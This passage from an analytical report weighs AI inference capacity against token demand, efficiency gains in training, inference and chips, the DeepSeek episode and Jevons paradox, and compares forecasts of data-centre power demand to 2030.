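Google said in the spring of 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. This figure very probably counts both input and output. If the ratio of input to output were 8 to 1, as in the first row of the table, Google would be producing about 130 million output tokens a second, less than 1 percent of the 20 billion that the racks could supply. The research newsletter Exponential View puts the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. At the same ratio, about 570 million of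 those would be output tokens, and producing them would take roughly 0.2 gigawatts.

Epoch AI also estimated what demand would be if programmers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at two large technology companies:

- Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. With 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day.
- Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6.
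- The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47 percent of developers used AI daily. That gives about 14 million heavy users.

Multiplying these out gives between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure treats a spending limit for some of Apple's engineers as the typical spending of all 14 million engineers, so it better describes possible demand in a few years' time. But the calculation leaves out everyone who is not a programmer. At 35 tokens a second per agent, the lower figure amounts to less than one agent running non-stop for each engineer, and the upper figure to about eight. With 128,000-token prompts, running just one agent non-stop for each engineer would occupy all 48,000 racks.

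Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

### How long would spare capacity last?

Both Google's traffic and Exponential View's total have grown about tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that inference capacity, for a fixed model and prompt length, grows about 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as the chips' total arithmetic speed. Their memory bandwidth has grown faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so arithmetic should become the tighter limit over time.

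If capacity starts at S times demand, the surplus disappears after

years = ln S ÷ ln (growth of demand ÷ growth of capacity)

The highest supply estimate, 20 billion tokens a second, is five times the highest demand estimate, 4 billion, but the two assume different prompt lengths. The figures for programmers assume about 25,000 tokens of input per request. At that length, supply is 6 billion tokens a second, which is between 1.5 and 30 times demand. If demand grows 10-fold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, a fivefold surplus lasts ln 5 ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4) years, or about 18 months. The table shows how many months each surplus would last, including cases where capacity grows faster or demand grows more slowly.

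| Capacity relative to demand | Demand 10×, capacity 3.4× | Demand 10×, capacity 4.6× | Demand 5×, capacity 3.4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| 5 times | 18 | 25 | 50 |
| 30 times | 38 | 53 | 106 |

The capacity needed depends most on how fast demand grows, and tenfold annual growth may not last. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago. If the number grew about tenfold in the latest year, it must have grown about 33-fold the year before, which would mean that growth has already slowed.

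The 4.6-fold growth in the middle column comes from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026). It measures something different from the May estimate of 3.4-fold growth, so it is not an update of that figure. The May estimate is a long-run trend for one fixed model, based on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Li's figure covers a single year of chip sales and weights each chip by an index of its performance on agentic work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index, which also accounts for how fast chips communicate with one another. Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold over the same year, more slowly than the May trend.

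These measures can diverge widely. In a benchmark of agents reported by Forkast, a trade publication, a GB300 rack can run about 91,500 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, roughly 20 times as many as the older H200. In 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt, the gain from Hopper to the GB200 was less than twofold. Part of the 4.6-fold growth therefore probably reflects a shift in sales towards rack-scale systems, and that part will continue only if later generations of chips bring similar gains. Like all figures based on sales, the 4.6-fold figure also includes chips that are not yet installed and chips that developers use for research.

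### Does the surplus exist?

If the May estimate is right, the new racks alone could have served all the world's token traffic many times over. Yet GPU rental prices were rising that spring, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic was cutting users' quotas at peak hours. Either buyers were competing for chips they did not need, or chips in actual use produce far fewer tokens than the estimate implies.

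OpenAI's fleet supports the second explanation. At the end of 2025 it had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, of which roughly half would have served users if the company divided its computing as it had over the year. The Blackwell racks in the estimate equal about 8 million H100-equivalents and produce 20 billion tokens a second with short prompts. At that rate, OpenAI's inference chips could produce about 2.2 billion tokens a second, nearly four times the output of all the world's providers combined. Many of its chips are older and slower at inference, but counting only its Blackwells still gives more than twice the world's output.

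Published benchmarks also show much lower output. The estimate of 400,000 tokens a second per rack is about 5,600 per chip. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* listed 255 per chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's B200, with the same prompt and answer lengths. That model is larger, at 1.6 trillion parameters. The test also used a different system from the 72-chip rack and gave each user 75 tokens a second, which requires much smaller batches. These differences could explain most of the gap, but many commercial services share them. Epoch AI acknowledges that its uncorrected calculation overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average, though by less at high output. It also acknowledges that the fastest test systems were much smaller than a full rack.

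Several other things reduce output in practice:

- **Larger models.** GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. If half of that price was profit, as Epoch AI guesses, and Kimi sold at cost, each token took nearly four times as much computing. Supply at 25,000-token prompts would then be about 1.6 billion tokens a second.
- **Uneven demand.** The estimate has every chip working flat out all day. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, describe the load at inference sites as rising and falling with users' daily routines. A provider that builds for the busiest hour has idle chips at night unless it can fill them with other work.
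- **Research.** If training and experiments took up half the racks, the capacity available to users would fall by half.

These corrections overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate their effect. Still, they make the 20 billion look more like an upper limit than the chips' actual output. The estimate is more useful for comparing workloads, because an error in the chips' general efficiency affects every row of the table in much the same way.

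The demand figures also have flaws. A token from a model with 3 billion active parameters takes about a tenth of the arithmetic of one from Kimi K2.6, and Google's count does not separate the two. If small models account for most of the growth, a tenfold rise in tokens needs much less than a tenfold rise in capacity. Counting input and output tokens together can also overstate the growth in capacity needed. As agents account for more of the traffic, they add prompt tokens to the total, many of which the provider has already processed and stored.

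Much of this use is also free to the user. Google is probably the largest producer of tokens because it adds AI summaries to search results, which people receive without asking or paying. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they use, up to a limit. Such tokens take up capacity, but they are poor evidence of what people would buy at a price that covered the cost. Even for paid use, Dubach finds that volume has grown roughly as fast as prices have fallen. Demand at a constant price must therefore have grown more slowly than the token counts.

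Developers' spending gives a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. Even allowing for cheaper chips, this is well below tenfold. These figures do not measure user demand directly, because they include research and are limited by how many chips suppliers can deliver. Still, the capacity users need seems more likely to be growing three- to fivefold a year than tenfold. Capacity growing 3.4-fold a year would keep up with the lower end of that range.

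### How much compute goes to inference

The best evidence on how developers divide their compute is about OpenAI, and it suggests that inference is taking a growing share. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) cites press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to research and development other than final training runs. By 2025, research and inference used about the same amount of compute.

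McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* estimates that inference accounted for 20.9 gigawatts of industry-wide data-centre demand in 2025, or 48 percent of the total, and training for 23.1 gigawatts. It projects that inference will rise to 93.3 gigawatts in 2030, or 60 percent, and training to 62.2 gigawatts. These figures come from McKinsey's own demand model. The 2025 split is close to OpenAI's even split, but this may be a coincidence because the two cover very different sets of chips.

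A large part of the world's AI compute is used for work other than chatbots and coding agents. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together own about a third of the total, but they use some of it for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Google also rents part of its share to cloud customers. Recommender systems serve users, so running them counts as inference in the broad sense, but token counts don't include it.

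The line between research and inference is also becoming harder to draw. Reinforcement learning generates huge numbers of trial answers, which puts the same demands on chips as serving customers does. Developers' own engineers also use coding agents heavily, and Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending on them as soaring. An accountant would count both uses as research, but both need chips with fast memory, so a developer can switch these chips to serving customers at busy times, though this delays the research.

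## Can better software and chips replace new data centres?

The main alternative to building new data centres is to get more out of the existing ones. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 27 megawatts of facility power in 2024. If training methods improve threefold a year and chips do a third more computing per watt each year, the power needed to train an equally good model falls fourfold a year, to about 1.7 megawatts by 2026. Serving users could also take little power. Epoch AI estimates that the newest chips could produce all the world's tokens with roughly 0.2 gigawatts. Even ten times that would be small beside the 30 gigawatts of AI chips sold by the end of 2025. On these figures, AI companies should improve their software and replace old chips instead of building new sites.

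This is the strongest case against a large expansion, and its arithmetic is sound. But it depends on people continuing to want roughly the same quality and quantity of results as today.

### How fast each kind of efficiency improves

AI can become more efficient through better training methods, better inference methods, smaller models that match older large ones, and chips that compute more per watt. The table gives annual gains. Inference methods and smaller models have no good separate rates, because the usual evidence is the price of a given quality of answer, and improvements in either one lower that price.

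| Source of efficiency | Gain per year | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 2.1 to 4 times | Compute needed to reach a given performance |
| Inference methods and smaller models | about 3 times | Cost of a given quality of answer, after allowing for cheaper hardware |
| Newer chips | 1.26 to 1.4 times | Computing per watt |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for training. It compared 230 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares this with a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about fourfold a year. The low figure of 2.1 was reconstructed from laboratory experiments, as described below.

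For inference, the same post quotes *Price of Progress*, which found a gain of about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The paper used only open models, to reduce the effect of changes in sellers' profits. Raw prices fall faster. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use a ninefold annual fall, the slowest of several published estimates. Dividing that by their figure for hardware, 1.4, leaves 6.4, about twice the threefold gain, so up to half of the 6.4 may come from competition between sellers.

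The rate of efficiency gains for chips comes from EPRI's historical range, and OpenAI's fleet fits it. Between 2023 and 2025, the company's compute grew 17-fold while its power grew 9.5-fold, so compute per watt rose about 34% a year.

Replacing chips in existing buildings would add little computing capacity. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs through October 2025, which draw up to 5.8 gigawatts with their servers and networks. The same power would run about 2.8 million GB200s, equivalent to 7 million H100s. Replacing every Hopper chip in the world would therefore add the equivalent of 3 million H100s, while buyers were on course to add about 33 million in 2026. If the replacements were twice as efficient as the GB200, the gain would be 10 million, still less than a third of that year's additions. Many older halls would also need new cooling systems, because a GB200 rack draws about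 150 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Owners also had little reason to retire working H100s in 2026, because rental prices were rising.

### The DeepSeek episode

In December 2024, DeepSeek released a model called V3 and stated in its technical report that the training run cost $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and coding. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that if a leading model cost so little, the industry had ordered far too many chips.

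DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was accurate but covered only the final training run. The company multiplied 2.79 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said in its report that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs, which other developers' accounts show usually cost several times as much as the final run. The figure also left out the cost of buying the chips.

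Still, the training run itself took about one-eleventh as many GPU-hours as Llama 3.1 405B, which needed about 31 million, and V3 matched or beat Llama on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. The two models learned from similar amounts of text, but V3 applied only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to each token, while Llama applied all 405 billion. This design, called mixture of experts, was already well known, but DeepSeek used it skilfully and published the details, so other developers could copy them.

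Capital spending rose after the crash. Within weeks, Alphabet, Google's parent, announced $75 billion of capital spending for 2025, and it eventually spent about $91 billion. Amazon announced about $100 billion, and Meta kept to its plan of $60 to $65 billion. By July Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before the crash. The companies with the most to gain from cheaper methods did not treat them as a reason to build less, though this doesn't prove that the spending was wise.

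### If the price halves, does use double?

As Nvidia's shares fell, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that "Jevons paradox" had struck again. The economist William Stanley Jevons had argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines raised Britain's consumption of coal, because cheaper steam power found so many new uses. Economists call the general phenomenon the rebound effect. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, written here as e:

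use = k × price⁻ᵉ

where k stands for everything else that affects demand. Suppose a software improvement lets each chip produce twice as many tokens, and sellers halve the price. The capacity needed is then the new use divided by two.

| Elasticity | Use after the price halves | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |

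Efficiency gains free capacity only if the elasticity of demand is below 1, meaning that use grows by a smaller factor than efficiency. A threefold gain, about a year's progress in inference, would cut the capacity needed by 42% at an elasticity of 0.5 and raise it by 73% at 1.5.

Taken at face value, data on AI use suggest an elasticity of 1 or more. Google's token traffic has grown about tenfold a year, which implies an elasticity of ln 10 ÷ ln 9, or 1.05, if prices fell ninefold a year, and 2.1 if they fell threefold. Dubach finds that paid use has grown about as fast as prices have fallen, which implies an elasticity close to 1.

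But these figures are not true elasticities, because k also changed. Over the same years, models became much better at programming and Google added automatic search summaries. If such changes caused half of the growth in use (measured in logarithms), the elasticity would be between 0.5 and 1.05. Efficiency would then have freed capacity, but new uses would have filled it faster.

That possibility matters for forecasts, since the need for new capacity could drop sharply if new uses stopped appearing. It has less bearing on growth so far. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, while both companies were already benefiting from every efficiency gain in the table. The growth that builders cite already reflects those gains, so some critics count them twice by subtracting them again.

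Developers also use better training methods to make better models rather than to train the old ones on fewer chips. Each year, training methods improved about threefold, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold.

### Do better methods need more compute?

A company short of chips may not be able to compensate by hiring more researchers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that algorithmic progress comes from ingenuity alone. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improvements one at a time with older techniques, and measured how much extra compute each change required. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together,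 including the change to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

They then trained models of several sizes and found that some improvements grow with scale. The Transformer replaced an older design called the LSTM. At a fairly weak target performance the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a stronger target 29 times less. The loss of the two designs falls at different rates as compute rises, so the advantage keeps widening. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gave the following breakdown:

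- **LSTM to Transformer:** 352-fold
- **A better balance between model size and training data:** 3.7-fold
- **Everything else:** 2.6-fold

The product is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. The first two items, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over ten years. If this is right, a developer that stops increasing its training compute also loses part of the benefit of better methods.

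The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the measured slope for the LSTM would change it considerably. Ho and colleagues attributed only about 20 percent of the total gain to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became important. Their reconstruction leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, some of which could come from improvements that work at any scale.

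In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used in the original published experiments behind 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or with only eight H100s. A quarter took negligible computation, although some of those needed many chips for a short time. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight GPUs.

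These results are consistent, because a method can take little computing power to invent but a lot to benefit from. The Transformer was developed on a single machine, but if the extrapolation above holds, it brings the largest gains when used to train large models. A more recent example is Muon, an improved procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. It emerged from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible on eight H100s, and developers later used it in trillion-parameter models such as Kimi K2.

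Barnett's figures are a lower bound on the computation the inventors used, because published papers omit failed experiments and others often run the large-scale tests. The figures also exclude private work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Among innovations that took appreciable computation, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and the typical hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's fleet. Developers spend much more than this on experiments, which suggests either that finding a good method takes many failures or that most of the money goes on proving it at full scale.

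Gundlach and colleagues suspect the second. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small trial, so researchers without large clusters could miss it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this could slow algorithmic progress if training compute stopped growing. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no bottleneck in sight, which Davidson counts as evidence against such a slowdown.

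### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI's November 2026 data show faster progress in pretraining than any of the annual rates above would suggest. They give the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 percent, and the later model about 47 percent.

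Most of the improvement was recent. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from the later stages of training. Cotra and Denain, who found the sevenfold acceleration with Cunningham, date its start to February 2026.

One reading is that OpenAI found much more efficient methods. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who attributes a very large part of the speed-up in AI research to gains in compute efficiency, more than to growth in compute itself. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining could conceivably begin in 2027. A sudden jump would also fit Gundlach and colleagues' description of algorithmic progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare large changes. If that description is right,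 a steady threefold rate is only an average, and builders who plan around it could build far too much capacity or far too little.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, offers a more mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, according to gw, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and also use a stock of chips that had grown much faster than its training runs. gw does not insist on this explanation but thinks any alternative should have to be shown to be better.

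A rough calculation suggests that more chips alone could plausibly explain much of the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76. If loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.057, the exponent from the 2020 scaling-law paper, that fall takes (0.91 ÷ 0.76)^(1 ÷ 0.057), or about 24 times the compute. Grok 4 used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. The result is very sensitive to the exponent, which is unknown for OpenAI's code, and to any minimum below which the loss cannot fall. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would test this explanation.

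The measurement also has problems. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons, and it acknowledges that the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Two broader indexes of model capability, ECI and MCI, show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If they are right, part of the improvement from pretraining appears only when a model produces long outputs, which requires inference capacity.

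### Will cheaper models catch up?

A different argument against expansion grants that more compute makes better models but denies that the improvement will go on being worth much. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compare a leading developer, whose spending on training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 every year. Both benefit from the same improvements in chips and methods, which together make each dollar 3.9 times as effective every year. With their scaling law,

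loss = 1070 × C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

the leader's advantage first grows and then shrinks. Putting their numbers into the formula, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years it is down to 0.09, although the leader is by then spending about 340,000 times as much. The cause is the floor of 1.7, which both developers approach and neither can pass. With the smaller exponent of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years instead, so the timing is much less certain than the direction.

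Users who only run models catch up sooner. When inference costs fall tenfold, they can run a model ten times as large, which corresponds to about 100 times the training compute. In price data, the gap between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed considerably by 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Data based on model size instead of price were inconclusive.

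*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. That is weak evidence about usefulness, because no model can score above 100 percent and the best were already close. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that cheap models must eventually catch up on any accuracy score, because such scores have a ceiling. The time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete, has no ceiling, but the paper still finds sharply diminishing returns on this measure from using more compute for inference.

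The counterargument, based on demand, is that buyers pay for finished work, and small differences in accuracy add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without error in 37 percent of attempts, compared with 13 percent for a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson find the same effect in their own model, where the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. They are also unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let a model learn things it would not learn by imitating human text. Those methods have produced much of the progress since 2025.

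Buyers' behaviour so far supports the reply to the catching-up argument. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6 and still found customers. OpenAI's loss figures also support it, because a modest-looking drop from 0.91 to 0.76 separated GPT-4 from a model doing original mathematics. The catching-up argument does show that any given level of ability soon becomes cheap, so a developer that builds capacity on the strength of a lead has to keep renewing that lead.

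### Which uses efficiency can free from new capacity

Efficiency gains can most easily replace new data centres when the required quality is fixed. Once a model translates, summarises or sorts documents well enough, a smaller one will soon do the same work, and the number of documents limits growth in demand. Ordinary chat is close to this. By the estimates for the GB200 generation, generating a billion output tokens a second takes 0.4 gigawatts when prompts are short. If efficiency tripled each year, that would fall to less than 0.05 gigawatts in two years, so even a fivefold rise in use would fit within the original power.

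Long agentic tasks initially need about 14 gigawatts for the same output, or less if the provider stores text it has already processed. If efficiency tripled each year, this would fall to 1.6 gigawatts after two years. But if use also grew tenfold a year, the requirement would end up 11 times higher than it began, while threefold growth would leave it unchanged. The need for new data centres to run agents therefore depends mainly on how fast use grows, and efficiency determines how much of that growth existing sites can absorb.

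Early trials of new research ideas often need little computing capacity, and better methods reduce that need further. The compute needed to confirm that an idea works at full scale does not fall in the same way, because full-scale runs keep growing. Efficiency gains free the least capacity in the largest training runs. A developer could match last year's best model with about a third of the compute, but its competitors will use the same gains to train a better one.

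## What do forecasts of data-centre demand predict, and how far can they be trusted?

Efficiency gains can offset only part of the growth in AI use, so the case for building more data centres depends on how much growth to expect. Forecasts are hard to compare because some measure electric capacity and others electricity consumed, and some cover only AI while others cover all computing.

McKinsey's *Data center demands* estimates global demand for capacity. *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook*, from the property-services company JLL, estimates how much capacity will open, and BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) does the same for the United States. The International Energy Agency (IEA) instead forecasts electricity use in terawatt-hours (one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours), most recently in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.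 Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, modelled US data-centre electricity use to 2030 in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. The boldest forecast looks only a year ahead. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis expect about as much capacity to open in 2027 as, by their count, the whole world had built by the end of 2024.

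| Forecaster | Date | Region | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | April 2025 | World | Demand for capacity, all computing | 82 GW in 2025, 219 GW in 2030 (156 GW for AI) |
| Epoch AI with EPRI | August 2025 | World and US | AI capacity that is plausible on current trends | Over 100 GW in 2030, over 50 GW of it in the US |
| JLL | 2026 | World | Capacity of all data centres, including companies' own | 97 GW added from 2025 to 2030, for a total of about 200 GW |
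| IEA | April 2026 | World | Electricity used by all data centres | 485 TWh in 2025, 950 TWh in 2030 |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | US | Electricity used by all data centres | 192 TWh in 2024, 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521–843) |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US | Installed capacity of all data centres | 118 GW in 2030 |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | October 2026 | World | IT capacity at cloud and rented sites | More than 50 GW added in 2027 |

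The IEA's and McKinsey's world forecasts for 2030 agree more closely than they appear to, because they use different units. The IEA's 950 TWh is an average of 108 gigawatts over the 8,760 hours of a year. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres use about half of their grid-connection capacity on average, because operators keep a lot in reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. If that holds worldwide, the IEA's figure implies about 217 gigawatts of capacity, almost the same as McKinsey's 219. But the 50 percent is a rough estimate, and at 60 percent the result would be 181 gigawatts.

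The agreement between forecasts is also less reassuring than it looks because the forecasters share data and methods. McKinsey and Smith and colleagues both use figures from IDC, a market-research company that tracks shipments of servers and chips. Mytton notes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the IEA built its world model by extending the Berkeley laboratory's method. An error in the shipment data could therefore affect several forecasts.

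Forecasters agree less about AI's share of the total, even for the present. McKinsey attributes 54 percent of 2025 demand to AI, while JLL puts AI at about a quarter of data-centre workloads that year. For 2030, McKinsey forecasts 71 percent and JLL forecasts half. Gartner, another market-research company, expects AI servers to use close to half of data-centre power by then, according to Tom's Hardware. A share of workloads need not equal a share of power, but the differences are large enough that forecasts with similar totals can include quite different amounts of AI demand.

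### How forecasters get their numbers

One method starts from chip sales. Forecasters multiply the number of chips sold by the power each needs, add an allowance for cooling and other equipment, and subtract chips that have reached the end of their life. This gives a sound estimate of recent capacity, but extending it to 2030 requires a guess about when growth will slow. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. If their total computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year and their efficiency kept improving by a third a year, the power needed would nearly double every year and reach about 825 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Running constantly, those chips would use more than a fifth of the world's electricity. No forecast in the table is close to this. Epoch AI and EPRI's forecast of 100 gigawatts would require growth of only 27 percent a year from the same 30 gigawatts.

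Smith and colleagues report that chip orders let analysts see only six months to two years ahead. Forecasts beyond that have been unstable. IDC has cut its estimates of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half, while raising its revenue projections. Some of the change is because buyers are moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. IDC also assumes that silicon supply limits the market, so its forecasts partly reflect what factories can make rather than what users need.

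Even if the number of chips were known exactly, their electricity use would be uncertain. The Berkeley laboratory's previous report, in 2024, assumed that inference servers worked at 40 percent of their capability on average. After industry experts called this much too high, Smith and colleagues adopted a rate that reaches only 20 percent by 2030. One of their scenarios raises both this rate and idle servers' power draw by ten percentage points, which increases US consumption in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh with the same number of chips.

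Another method is to count construction sites. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 facilities, and Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track the largest AI sites. This works well over short periods because sites take a year or two to build and are hard to hide. But most of the sites that will open in 2030 are still only plans, and forecasters have to guess how many will be built. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) counts more than 200 gigawatts of announced capacity worldwide and forecasts just over 100 gigawatts of new capacity within five years.

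Server shipments and counts of building sites can give very different impressions of the same year. TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* infers from server shipments that US data centres will add 15.5 gigawatts in 2026. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline Climate, a data company, had counted 5 gigawatts under construction for that year and up to 11 more that developers had announced but not visibly started. Sightline's total of up to 16 gigawatts is close to TrendForce's, but reaching it would have required developers to build the unstarted sites unusually fast.

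Grid operators ask utilities how much power their customers have requested, and usually reduce the figures before using them. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecast in 2025 that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would add 33 gigawatts of demand by 2031. EPRI's 2026 forecast starts from existing and announced projects, then assumes how many developers will finish and how heavily they will use the sites. According to Mytton, the EPRI forecast for US data-centre consumption in 2030 ranges from 383 to 793 TWh.

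The remaining method, modelling use, addresses the question of need most directly. It multiplies the number of tasks by the energy each takes, but both quantities are changing very fast. The IEA estimates that the energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centres consume. But agentic work and video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. Three years of tenfold gains would offset a thousandfold increase, so the forecast depends heavily on how soon people adopt these new uses and how often they use them.

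### Need and planned supply

McKinsey's forecast is the only one in the table meant to measure demand, and it assumes a scenario called "continued momentum". JLL, BloombergNEF and SemiAnalysis forecast how much capacity builders will finish. The IEA and the Berkeley laboratory forecast how much electricity the equipment will use, and Epoch AI and EPRI extend past trends. None of these forecasts shows how much capacity customers would buy at a price that covered its cost, so none can establish by itself that the expansion is justified. JLL acknowledges that growth in inference depends on the rapid adoption of applications that do not yet exist at scale.

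Planned supply is still evidence of demand when companies are spending their own money. A hyperscaler that starts construction and orders transformers evidently expects customers, and it probably knows more about them than an outside forecaster does. An announcement costs far less, so it is weaker evidence.

BloombergNEF's forecast of data-centre capacity can become circular because it depends partly on what developers announce. In July 2026 BloombergNEF raised its forecast for US capacity in 2030 by 52 percent, from about 78 to 118 gigawatts, mainly because developers had announced another 101 gigawatts of projects since December. If that explained the whole increase, each announced gigawatt added about 0.4 gigawatts to the forecast. A developer who then cites the higher forecast to lenders as proof of demand is partly citing other developers' announcements, and the next forecast will include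 any project the lenders finance.

The new projects are also risky. BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with 87 gigawatts between them, came from companies that had never built a data centre. It puts the average time from early planning to completion at 5.3 years for hyperscalers and 8.4 for other developers. At that pace, a project that began planning in early 2026 would open in 2031 or 2034, too late to count towards a 2030 forecast. Development is getting faster, and some projects were well advanced before they were announced, but the upward revision depends on such exceptions becoming common.

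BloombergNEF separately estimated from forecasts of chip sales that the US would need 207 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity between 2023 and 2033. It expects developers to build 63 gigawatts less than that because it thinks energy supply will limit construction. This suggests chip buyers will want more sites than they can get. But chip forecasts also depend on customers' plans to build data centres, so the two estimates are only partly independent.

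### Duplicate requests for power

Requests for grid connections exaggerate demand even more than announcements do. A developer planning one data centre may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it can get a connection soonest, so the same project can appear in several queues. Other developers apply without a customer, or even a site, hoping to sell their place in the queue.

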